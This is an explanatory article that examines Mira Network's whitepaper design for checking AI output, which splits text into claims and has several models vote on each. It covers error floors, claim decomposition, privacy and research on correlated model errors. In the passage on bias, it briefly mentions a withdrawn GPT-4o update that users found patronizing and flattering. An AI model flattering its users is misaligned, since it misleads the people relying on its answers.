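# Mira Network's whitepaper design: checking AI output by splitting it into claims and polling several models

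## What problem is Mira meant to solve, and what does it propose?

Mira Network is a blockchain project for checking AI-written text. Several AI models vote on each statement in the text, with no central judge, and the people who run those models deposit money that they can lose for careless or dishonest votes. Ninad Naik, Sidhartha Doddipalli and Karan Sirdesai set out the design in a whitepaper, a document describing a crypto project's technology. The crypto exchange Binance calls it a "Litepaper" in its overview of the project and dates it to the last quarter of 2024.

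Aroha Labs, which the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki places in San Francisco, develops Mira. Sirdesai is its chief executive, according to CoinDesk's *Mira*. Naik previously led AI work at Uber and Amazon, according to The Cryptonomist's *Mira, the crypto network for a decentralized AI* (2025). Investors had put in $9 million by July 2024. A test version of the network started in early 2025, and the full network opened that September.

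A customer submits a text and specifies the field of expertise it calls for and a consensus threshold, the number of models that must agree before a statement gets a verdict. The network splits the text into claims, short statements that are each true or false by themselves. In Binance's example, a compound statement about a medical treatment becomes separate claims about dosage, drug interactions and contraindications. The network sends the claims to node operators, the people or companies that run AI models for it and earn fees for doing so. Each operator's model, called a verifier model, returns an answer on the claims it receives, and the network counts the answers against the threshold. The customer then gets a certificate, a signed record of the verdict on each claim and the models that agreed on it. Each operator also puts down a deposit, called a stake, and the network can take part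 or all of it if the operator's answers look random or malicious.

### The argument for a group of models

Mira's founders want to remove the need for people to check AI output. In The Defiant's *Mira reaches major milestone*, Sirdesai describes today's AI as "constrained by the need for human verification" and promises to remove that bottleneck. In Naik's *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (2024), a research paper from the same quarter as the whitepaper, a leading model of the time wrote 78 exam questions and got 21 of them wrong, an error rate of 26.9%. If each step of a longer task goes wrong that often, and the errors are independent, a task of five steps contains at least one error about 79% of the time. At ten steps the figure is about 96%, which is too high for the system to run unattended.

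Naik's paper and the published summaries of the whitepaper share a line of reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Language models make two kinds of error, hallucination and bias.
2. Training against either one makes the other worse.
3. Every single model therefore has a minimum error rate that more training cannot remove.
4. Different models fail in different places, so a varied group that has to agree can get below that minimum.
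5. A group that one party picks inherits that party's bias, so the choice of models should lie with many independent parties.

Naik defines hallucination as output that is internally consistent but factually wrong, and bias as a systematic deviation from the truth that comes from a model's training data or architecture. This definition of bias is broader than the usual one in computing, which Aalto University's *Hallucination, bias and misinformation* gives as systematic favoritism or discrimination against certain groups. A model that flatters its users is biased in Naik's sense because it consistently errs in the same direction. blocmates' *Mira Network* (2025), an explainer from a crypto outlet some of whose team are involved with Mira, cites a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after users complained of its patronizing tone.

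Naik uses "precision" in two senses. He calls hallucinations "precision errors" and biases "accuracy errors", but when he reports results, precision has its standard meaning, the share of approved items that are correct. Either hallucination or bias can make an item incorrect.

Naik argues that training against one error worsens the other, which he calls the "training dilemma", and he attributes this to the choice of training data. If a developer trains a medical model only on one country's official guidelines, the model's answers will be consistent but will lean toward that country's practice. If the developer adds every other country's guidelines, plus textbooks and patient forums, the answers will lean less, but the sources will contradict each other, so the model is more likely to blend two of them into a dosage that neither contains.

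### Is there an error floor?

Naik asserts that perfect reliability is "mathematically impossible" because neural networks work with probabilities. He compares them to a weather forecast, which can be very good but never guaranteed. He cites a machine-learning textbook but derives nothing from it.

The reason given is also too weak to support the conclusion. A probabilistic system can put nearly all of its probability on the right answer, as any current model does when asked for the capital of France. Even if some errors were unavoidable, the minimum rate might be one in a million, which is too low to justify building a network of paid verifiers. A group of probabilistic models is also a probabilistic system, so the argument, if it worked, would apply to Mira as well.

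The research paper *Why language models hallucinate*, the basis for an OpenAI post of the same name for general readers, contains a related theorem that links generating statements to the seemingly easier task of judging them. The theorem applies to a model that sorts a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of missorting the test, so a model that missorts 10% would generate errors at a rate of roughly 20% or more. Missorting is rare for spelling, which has patterns a model can learn. But a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from anything else in the data, so a model that has not memorized it can only guess.

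This is the best support for the error floor, and it also suggests why a group might help, because two models that each invent a birthday will seldom invent the same one. But the bound does not make false claims mathematically inevitable, since a system can decline to answer, as Aalto University's course material points out. OpenAI compares two models that answered about the same share of questions correctly, 22% and 24%. The first was wrong on 26% of questions and the second on 75%, almost entirely because the first left about half the questions unanswered and the second about 1%. OpenAI puts much of the blame on scoring systems that reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know".

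Models differ widely in this habit. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model from its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had a rate of 59%.

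GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate is its share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, which include partial answers and refusals, so it does not mean the model is wrong 59% of the time. If a model answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate would mean about 21 wrong answers to the other 35, and a 4% rate would mean one or two. By the same measure, OpenAI's cautious model would score 33% and its guessing model 99%. The questions are also hard. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. A model with a low rate does not necessarily know more than others. The most accurate model on the early November list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 68%, was not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates.

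Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. Together with the 11% rate, that implies about 59 correct answers, between four and five wrong ones, and some 37 questions with a partial answer or none. Leaving aside partial answers, about 93% of the answers it gave were correct. Naik's group of three models reached about 96% in 2024, but on different and probably easier questions, so the two numbers don't show which method is better. They do make it hard to argue that a single model's error rate must stay near 27%.

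Naik's group of three models also works by abstaining. It approved the 45 of 78 questions on which all three models gave the required answer and withheld approval from the other 33. Mira should therefore be compared with a single model that abstains when its confidence is low, to see which is better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong. A group has one advantage that doesn't depend on a theorem about error floors, because a single model can be confident and wrong, and a different model's disagreement may be the only warning.

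### Is the training trade-off a necessity?

Naik writes that curated data "inevitably" brings in bias. He cites a 2019 study of gender bias in the numerical representations that language models use for words, where removing the bias somewhat reduced performance on other tasks. One example of such a trade-off doesn't establish a general rule.

Statistics has a similar trade-off. The expected squared error of an estimate is the sum of its squared bias, its variance (how much it scatters from one sample to the next), and noise that no method can remove. With a fixed amount of data, a more flexible method usually lowers the bias and raises the variance. But more data of the same kind lowers the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. The trade-off holds for a given amount of resources, and developers of language models have kept increasing the resources they use.

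Developers can also adjust more than the training data. The interpretability company Goodfire trained Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, with a reward based on signals read from inside the model. Goodfire's *Large Language Models* reports 58% fewer hallucinations with no loss on performance benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure bias in Naik's sense, so the model may now be more biased in some direction that nobody tested. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a large cut in hallucinations must visibly worsen something else. The training dilemma is best read as a plausible tendency when a developer can adjust only the data. The case for using a group of models does not depend on it, because it requires only that models still make mistakes and do not all make the same ones.

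### Why decentralize the choice of models?

The argument so far doesn't require a blockchain, since one company could query three models and publish the result. But the whitepaper, as quoted by IQ.wiki, calls for verification "based on decentralized consensus instead of centralized authority". blocmates explains that when one party controls the models, the output reflects that party's choices. For example, if that party picks three models trained on similar English-language text, the models will agree on the errors in that text.

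The worry is reasonable, but the evidence that Mira's founders offer comes from the arrangement they warn against. Naik chose the three models in his experiment himself, and dropped a smaller version of Llama, Meta's open model, because it did worse than the large one. This curation appears to have helped. An open network has to get the same effect from rules and payments. Letting operators choose their own models does not guarantee variety, since independent operators who all want to keep costs down may well settle on the same cheap model. According to Binance, Mira itself begins with operators it has vetted and opens up in later phases.

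Decentralization is most clearly useful when the person relying on a verdict distrusts the person who commissioned it. A hospital checking its own chatbot can choose its own panel of models, but a patient who reads that the chatbot's advice "passed verification" has more reason to ask who chose the panel and whether anyone could have altered the result.

Blockchains were built for that kind of distrust. A blockchain is a shared database, usually a record of payments. Many computers, called nodes, keep copies of it, and no single owner controls it. In a bank, one authority approves a payment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus* (2023) explains that on a blockchain, multiple nodes check the payment against agreed rules, and a consensus mechanism keeps all participants in agreement on what the database contains. A token is a unit of value that the database tracks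 and that people can hold, send and trade. Customers pay fees in Mira's token, MIRA. Operators deposit it as their stake and earn it as a reward, and its holders vote on changes to the network.

Giving each node one vote would not work, because anyone could set up a thousand nodes under false names. Blockchains prevent this by making influence expensive. Under proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses, nodes compete to solve a numerical puzzle that has no use in itself, so influence requires computing power and electricity. Under proof of stake, nodes deposit tokens, their influence grows with the deposit, and they can lose the deposit if they break the rules. Mira combines the two. Its nodes run AI models on claims instead of solving puzzles, and they must also deposit a stake, which is meant to discourage operators from skipping the work and guessing.

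Mira borrows the term "consensus" from blockchains but uses it more broadly. Any node can instantly check the solution to a Bitcoin puzzle, and the ledger shows whether an account holds enough money for a payment. No such test exists for a claim about drug interactions, so an operator's answer can only be compared with other operators' answers. "Consensus" in Mira therefore means agreement about whether a claim is true as well as about what the database contains, though only the database question can be settled by rules.

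### The long-term aim

Mira's founders regard the checking network as a step toward what they call a "synthetic foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. According to The Cryptonomist's summary of the whitepaper, the synthetic version would build verification into text generation, so that its output would be free of errors from the start. Binance describes a gradual route there, from checking simple facts to reconstructing complex content, while verified facts accumulate on the blockchain for other applications to use.

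A system that checked its text while writing it would be attractive partly because it would avoid a delay. In Naik's experiment, checking could begin only once the text was finished, and he gives the resulting delay as one reason his method suits batch work better than live use.

But this aim is hard to reconcile with the argument for it. If no single model can be free of errors, a synthetic foundation model cannot be a single model in the ordinary sense, however many verified facts it is trained on. It would have to remain a group of models that check one another during generation, and be only as reliable as their agreement. The Cryptonomist and Binance both describe the goal but give no method for reaching it.

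## How does a text become claims, and how do claims get a verdict?

Until a synthetic foundation model exists, Mira's design checks text that a person or a model has already written. The customer specifies a subject area, and the network routes claims to operators that specialize in it, according to CoinDesk. The customer also chooses a consensus threshold, which determines whether a claim gets a verdict when operators disagree. If two of three operators call a claim true, the customer gets a verdict if the threshold was two of three, but not if it was all three.

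Published accounts differ on whether the customer has this choice. CoinDesk and Binance both describe it as a setting. ChainCatcher's *Messari releases Mira research report*, a news item about the crypto research firm's report, gives a fixed rule that more than two-thirds of the nodes must agree. That means seven nodes out of ten, or all three out of three, since two of three is exactly two-thirds. The rule may be a default, or the design may have changed after the whitepaper.

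The network then splits the text into claims. In an example from blocmates, a sentence describing Arsenal as a London club with three Champions League titles becomes one claim about the location and one about the titles. The first is true, and the second was false when blocmates published the example in May 2025, since Arsenal had won none. If the whole sentence got a single verdict of "false", the reader would not know which half to fix.

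Each claim next becomes a multiple-choice question with two to ten options, according to Binance. The computing network io.net, a partner of Mira, instead describes yes/no questions in *Trustless AI* (2025). Either way, every verifier gets the same question. Suppose three models instead received the Arsenal sentence with a request to check it. One might reply that the club is in London, another that the number of titles is wrong, and the third that the sentence is mostly accurate. Nobody can count these replies against a threshold, because they answer different questions.

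The options also have to include the right answer. If the question were "How many titles has Arsenal won: two, three, four or five?", a verifier that knew the right number would still have to pick a wrong one.

The network distributes the questions at random so that no operator gets the whole text. Answers stay private until the count is finished, which also stops an operator from copying the majority. The customer then receives the certificate, which Binance says contains only the essential outcomes. CoinDesk says the customer can use it by itself or record it on a blockchain.

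A digital signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claims are true or that they cover everything in the text. To check whether a certificate belongs to a particular article, a reader needs at least the list of claims, and preferably a fingerprint of the article, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits a word. This check becomes harder as the certificate reveals less.

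### Who does the splitting?

CoinDesk says a "coordinator" splits the task into claims, sends them to the verifiers and tallies the answers. Binance says a "transformation layer" does the splitting. Neither says who runs the splitting step.

The party that splits the text into claims has more influence over the result than any single operator, because it reads the whole text, decides what counts as a claim and words the questions. If it drops an awkward sentence, the certificate will mislead even if every operator answers honestly. The founders' argument against letting one party pick the models applies equally to letting one party write the questions, but the published descriptions include no vote on how the text is split. Showing customers the claims beside the original text would be a simple partial remedy, since they could spot what is missing.

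### What can go wrong in the split

The sentence "She won again eight years later", from a biography of Marie Curie, cannot be judged on its own. The splitting step first has to restore the person, the prize and the year, as in "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911, eight years after her first." Binance and blocmates describe Mira's claims as "entity-claim pairs", which attach each statement to the person or thing it is about. That would restore Curie's name but not necessarily the prize or the year.

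Restoring too much context is also a mistake. Curie's first Nobel Prize was in physics and her second was in chemistry. If the splitting step copies the field from the first prize and produces "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics again in 1911", the verifiers will correctly reject the claim, and the customer may delete the original sentence even though it was correct.

*TriQua* (2026), a study of how to split text for fact-checking, includes an automatic check for missing context. A model first reads only the claim and marks any word that refers to something outside it, such as "she" or "that". It then searches the source text for what the word refers to. This should catch a leftover "she", but probably not the wrong prize, because "the Nobel Prize in Physics" can be understood without the source text.

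Another problem is that splitting a sentence can drop a causal claim. The obvious way to split "The bridge closed because inspectors found cracks" is into "The bridge closed" and "Inspectors found cracks in the bridge." If the city closed the bridge for a marathon and inspectors found the cracks while it was empty, the verifiers approve both claims because both are true, even though the original sentence is false about why the bridge closed.

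Keeping a claim that contains the "because" fixes this, but that claim is the original sentence again, so splitting has added only separate verdicts on the two easy parts. Binance writes that Mira's method maintains "logical relationships between claims", but it doesn't explain how. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) offers one possible approach. It instructs the model to identify the relationships in a sentence before splitting it, then uses a separate checklist to test whether the resulting claims express them correctly.

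A split can also weaken a statement. Binance's *What Is Mira (MIRA)?* (2025) illustrates the method with a sentence that calls the Eiffel Tower the "most famous landmark" of Paris, but in the resulting claim it is only a landmark there. The certificate would then cover a weaker statement than the one in the text, though leaving out "most famous" is defensible because fame is partly a matter of opinion. Since the example is an illustration, it may not be real output.

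Sometimes the model that splits the text into claims uses its own knowledge to correct an error. If the biography wrongly dated Curie's second prize to 1921, a well-trained model might write 1911 in the claim. The verifiers would approve that claim, and the text would be certified with the error still in it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to copy each claim exactly, however implausible, and not to rephrase or interpret it.

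Taken literally, that instruction would leave "She won again eight years later" unchanged. The splitting step has to fill in the text's omissions without correcting its errors, and it is not always easy to tell omissions from errors. The same system also allows at most four claims per sentence and ten in total. That is reasonable for a short answer, but a fifty-sentence report would get no more than ten.

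### How often does it go wrong?

The best measurements come from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, by Microsoft researchers Metropolitansky and Larson (2025). Three annotators labeled 6,490 sentences from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim.

Their own method, Claimify, handles each sentence in three stages. A model first removes anything that can't be verified, such as opinions. It then tries to resolve any ambiguity using the surrounding text. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims. It puts anything it inferred from context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that readers can see which words were not in the original.

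Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier methods of producing claims, using OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout. To test for missing context, they had a model write a version of each claim with all the context restored. They searched the web for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The last column below gives the share of claims whose verdict changed when the search engine was Google.

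| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details kept out | Verdict changes with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |

DnD covered the most verifiable details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. VeriScore's claims were faithful to the text, but VeriScore left out 44% of the details it should have checked. Claimify had the best balance but still missed about one verifiable detail in eight.

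The last column barely differs between methods. For 6.5% of Claimify's claims, the search supported only the short version and not the full one, which could lead a system like Mira's to approve a false statement. For another 5%, the search supported only the full version. Some of these differences may come from the search finding different pages rather than from the missing context. But if the combined 11.5% is roughly right and the errors are independent, a text of ten claims has about a 71% chance of containing at least one error.

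Adding verifiers does not fix a badly worded claim, because they all get the same wording with the same mistake. They can agree unanimously and still have judged the wrong claim.

If readers of the surrounding text would probably not agree on what a sentence means, Claimify labels the whole sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it. For example, a sentence that credits AI with advances in renewable energy and farming at two companies might mean that both advances happened at both companies, or that one happened at each. Claimify applied this label to 3.2% of sentences with GPT-4o and to 5.4% with another model, the highest rate among the three models tested.

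When Metropolitansky and Larson removed this stage, a combined score for including verifiable details and excluding unverifiable ones fell from 83.7 to 75.9. Removing the first stage, which filters out unverifiable material, lowered the score to 54.4. Neither change made a statistically significant difference to the missing-context results, so refusing ambiguous sentences leaves most of that problem unsolved.

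Missing dates are especially hard to catch. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous word, so Claimify may not flag it, although its truth depends on the year. This matters for Mira because, under Binance's roadmap, the network would write certificates to a blockchain, where other applications can reuse the verified facts. Verifiers could approve the California claim one year, and an application could look it up the next, when it is no longer true.

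None of these figures measures Mira's own splitting step, and Binance's overview gives no error rate for it. Naik's experiment didn't test splitting, because its models judged finished exam questions. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a current one may do better.

### Context against privacy

Restoring a claim's context also sends that context to the operators. Suppose a clinic submits a letter that contains the sentence "She should stop taking it before the operation." To be checkable, this has to become something like "A 62-year-old woman with a mechanical heart valve should stop taking warfarin before hip surgery." An operator who sees only this claim learns the patient's condition, her medication and her upcoming operation. The clinic can leave out her name, but the claim has to mention the heart valve because the advice depends on it.

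Under Metropolitansky and Larson's test, missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. In one of their examples, a John Smith supports government regulations while speaking on a podcast about electric cars. If the claim leaves out the podcast, a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of something else and reject it, so the claim has to mention the podcast. Mira could use the same rule to decide which details to hide, but a person or model would have to check the claim with and without the details to find out which ones matter, and would therefore see all of them.

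Random distribution also gives less protection when there are few operators. Suppose a text has two claims, and each goes to three operators drawn at random from the six with the right specialty. The chance that at least one operator gets both claims is 95%. With a hundred operators, it is about 9%. The coordinator could prevent this by deliberately sending the two claims to different operators, but that can't hide a text that contains only one claim.

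Binance places random distribution in the last of the network's three phases. The first phase uses vetted operators, and in the second, several copies of the same model answer each request. The roadmap scheduled a system for hosting private data for the second quarter of 2026, and then only on the test network. In every phase, whoever splits the text into claims reads the full text.

### The service that Mira documents

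Mira sells access to its checking through a website called Mira Console. A copy of Mira Network's *Quickstart* guide from June 10, 2026 takes a developer through a first request. The developer creates an account, adds money through the payment company Stripe, and sends a text in a field called "fact". The example is "The Earth orbits the Sun". The server replies with a series of progress messages:

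1. "extracting_claims" marks the start of the split.
2. "claims_extracted" lists the claims and their number. Here there is one, identical to the original sentence.
3. "verifying_claim" names the claim under review.
4. "claim_verified" gives the assessment "TRUE" and the consensus answer "A".
5. "completed" repeats the original text with all the verdicts and adds a request number and the amount of text the models processed.

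The "A" is presumably the option the models agreed on, which would fit the whitepaper's multiple-choice format. The reply lists the claims, so a customer can check how the text was split, but it leaves out the question and the options. It also leaves out the number of models and their individual votes, so the customer can't tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one.

Mira Network's *Mira Console Documentation*, in a copy from the same day, calls the Console "a centralized platform" for managing keys, billing and access. That phrase describes account administration and doesn't settle who does the checking. The page lists GPT-4 and Claude among the models, and a December 2025 copy of the home page, Mira Network's *AI Services for Verification & Inference*, adds Gemini. A diagram in Mira Network's *Introduction*, from January 2026, shows a request passing through a "Gatekeeper", which checks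 the key and balance, to a "Verify Service", which returns the result.

| Step | Whitepaper design, per Binance and CoinDesk | Documented service |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area and threshold | The customer chooses both | The example request has no field for either |
| Splitting | A coordinator or transformation layer | Yes, with the claims listed |
| Multiple-choice question | Yes, with two to ten options | An answer letter, but no question |
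| Judging | Independent operators with a stake | Several commercial models; no operators or stake |
| Private answers | Until consensus | Only the consensus appears |
| Certificate | Signed, with optional blockchain record | None in the reply |
| Payment | MIRA tokens | Prepaid balance through Stripe |

The missing steps may still exist. Operators could be working behind the Verify Service, and ChainCatcher names io.net and Aethir as companies that provide them. Developers' guides often leave out how a system works internally, and a December 2025 copy of Mira Network's *API Overview* mostly covers practical matters such as the limit of 1,000 requests a day.

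The missing certificate is harder to explain, because it is the part of the design that the customer is supposed to receive. Binance's roadmap scheduled its release on the full network for the first quarter of 2026, but the *Quickstart* from June 2026 does not mention it. Mira may have been late, or may offer it through another product.

Operators cannot run GPT-4, Claude or Gemini on their own machines because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not distribute copies of them. An operator who uses one of these models has to send the question to a service that offers it, so that service also receives the claim.

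## Does agreement among models show that a claim is true?

Mira's design counts a claim as verified when enough models agree on it. The founders' evidence that this works is a small experiment that Naik published in November 2024, using models that are now two years old. Naik reported enough numbers for a reader to check most of the results, and a few are inconsistent.

### Naik's experiment

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 multiple-choice questions for India's civil service exam, each with an answer. Two experts checked them, with a senior expert settling disagreements, and found 57 (73.1%) correct. Naik then sent the questions, without the answers, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each model replied with a single letter, and the system approved a question only if the models agreed.

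Naik gives full counts only for the three-model rule. The other counts below are the ones that fit his percentages.

| Rule | Approved | Wrong items approved | Correct items withheld | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 78 | 21 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Two models agree | 49 | 3 | 11 | 93.9% |
| All three agree | 45 | 2 | 14 | 95.6% |
| Two of three agree | 61 | 8 | 4 | 86.9% |

Agreement clearly filtered out errors, as the three-model rule stopped 19 of the 21 wrong questions. It also held back 14 of the 57 good ones, so its recall, the share of good questions it approved, was 75%. Someone would still have had to check the 33 withheld questions, 42% of the total, so the rule did not come close to removing the need for human verification.

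The third model added little. If the two-model test used two of the same three models, adding the third removed one more wrong question and three more correct ones. The difference in precision was not statistically significant (p = 0.265). With only 45 approvals, the 95% confidence interval for the three-model result runs from 85.2% to 98.8%, so the true error rate among approved items could be from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 7.

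Naik's table lists 14 true negatives (wrong items withheld) and 19 false negatives (correct items withheld), but these two numbers must have been swapped. Adding 19 to the 43 correct approvals would make 62 correct items, and there were only 57. Swapping the numbers back fixes the total and gives an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.843, which matches the one Naik reports. The table as printed gives 0.804.

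The two-of-three result has a bigger problem, because its published figures are inconsistent. Its precision of 86.9% implies 53 correct approvals out of 61, which would give an F1 score of 0.90, but Naik reports 0.845. His figures for agreement between pairs of models also rule out 61 approvals. The three pairs disagreed on 8, 11 and 10 questions, for a total of 29 disagreements. Any question that splits the panel produces at least two disagreeing pairs, so at most 14 questions can have split it. Adding those 14 to the 45 unanimous approvals gives at most 59 approvals. The 86.9% is therefore best treated as a rough figure.

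By the same count, the three models chose the same letter on at least 64 questions, yet the system approved only 45. Naik doesn't state the rule, but most likely the shared letter also had to match the answer Claude had written with the question. If so, all three models chose a different letter from the written answer at least 19 times. Claude wrote the questions and also judged them, which would normally make its vote suspect, but it seems to have contradicted its own earlier answers quite often.

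Disagreement did not always mean that a claim was false. The models split on a question stating that India's Cabinet Secretariat "was established in 1947". Naik points out that "established" could mean the office's formal creation or the start of its work. One of the two wrong approvals also involved ambiguity about time.

The 95.6% precision depends on the quality of the questions as well as on the panel. The panel approved 75% of the correct questions and about 10% of the wrong ones. At the same rates, precision would be 99% if the writer got 95% of the questions right, and 89% if the writer got half of them right. The 99% figure is probably too high, since a better writer's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to catch. The experiment did not test claim decomposition or a network of paid operators.

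### Why independence matters

If three models each get 10% of yes/no claims wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about one claim in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if half of each model's errors come from a cause all three share, such as a mistake that many websites repeat, they will all be wrong on about 50 claims in 1,000, and these votes will look the same as correct unanimous ones. When the three models agree, they will then be right about 94% of the time, compared with 99.9% if their errors were independent and 90% for a single model. Adding more models that make the same mistakes would not remove those 50 errors.

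*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Lyzr that cites Naik's results, calculates that a vote among five models can cut a 5% error rate to 0.11% if their errors are independent. The paper analyzes correlated errors separately, but it defends the independence assumption partly by noting that each run uses a different random seed. A new seed can change an answer when the model is unsure, but it doesn't correct a false fact that the model learned in training.

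Naik's evidence that the models are independent is kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance. His pairs of models scored between 0.76 and 0.83, which he considers an "optimal balance" between agreeing and failing separately. But good models agree mostly because they are both right, so kappa is weak evidence of whether their errors overlap.

Agreement among models can be misleading. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of math tutoring, three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in 100 items. Their kappa with each other was 0.755 to 0.781, close to Naik's range, but their kappa with the diagnosis the human raters agreed on was only 0.524 to 0.597. Some of the gap may come from the human diagnoses, because diagnosing a student is more open to interpretation than checking a fact, and the human raters initially agreed with each other less than the models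 did.

### How much do models' errors overlap?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

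When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. A network could avoid that by mixing companies, but more accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, whoever made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. A network that only checked for different model names would count them as two separate checks.

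The number of options makes a large difference here. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, points out that a unanimous error requires every model to be wrong and every model to land on the same wrong answer. If *s* is the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer, and there are *M* models, the rate of unanimous errors is

P(all *M* models are wrong) × *s*^*M*

With three models and *s* = 0.5, only one in eight joint failures looks like agreement. Liu tested models from four developers. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition where wrong answers can be almost any number, the panel never agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous errors made up 3% of answers on a graduate science test, 4% on a set of olympiad problems, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

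For a yes/no claim, *s* is 1 because there is only one wrong answer. Mira needs a fixed set of options so that it can count votes, but a short list removes much of the spread among wrong answers that makes agreement so convincing in mathematics. The ten-option version that Binance describes should work better than io.net's yes/no version, provided the extra options are plausible enough that models sometimes choose them by mistake.

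*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) confirms the link between accuracy and overlap. The researchers compared 130 models using a score that is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts. Without this correction, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would look similar because both are right on 81% of questions. The corrected score still rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

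They also found that models grade similar models generously. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, judging without an answer key, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version scored against a key, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Verifiers should therefore differ from the model that wrote the text as well as from each other.

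In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three more recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The constructed case above, with half of the errors shared, has a correlation of 0.47, so it was not especially pessimistic.

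Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three votes from these models therefore provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. However, the models were choosing the better of two responses, and their errors may overlap more or less when they check factual claims.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to Naik's exam questions. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come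 from better models or from outside sources, "not from consensus."

That conclusion is too strong for a system that can leave questions unanswered. The majority vote had to answer every question, and it included models that were right less than 60% of the time. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and wrong on five. A rule that required all fifteen to agree would have approved the 95 and at most those five, for a precision of at least 95%. Unanimous agreement was therefore stronger evidence that an answer was correct than the best model's answer alone. But the rule would have covered only about a third of the questions, compared with 58% in Naik's experiment.

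### Can a better panel reduce the overlap?

A supporter of Mira can reply that these panels were not varied enough, or that the models should have been given sources or specialist training. There is some evidence that variety and sources help.

Liu found that polling different models worked better than polling one model repeatedly. One model wrote twelve solutions to each problem in the 2024 AIME, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. The model's most frequent answer was right 37% of the time. Choosing by the vote of the four developers' models gave the right answer 57% of the time, the highest rate possible with those solutions.

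Adding weaker models for variety has mixed results. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

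Variety among models matters for Mira because, in the second phase of its roadmap as Binance describes it, several copies of one model answer each request. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a very similar setup by asking a small open model, Qwen3-8B, each question from a medical exam eight times. The model gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

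Specialist training might also help, and Mira's design sends claims to operators who specialize in the subject. But specialists trained on the same textbooks would share the textbooks' errors.

Wang and colleagues also tested retrieved evidence. When the eight answers matched, their system searched for documents that contradicted the answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time, and right ones 3.3–5.5%. A changed answer is a useful warning, but the model didn't change its answer in at least 73% of the unanimous errors. Their full method also checks whether the eight explanations support each other. It lowered the error rate to 9.0% by answering only a little over half of the unanimous questions.

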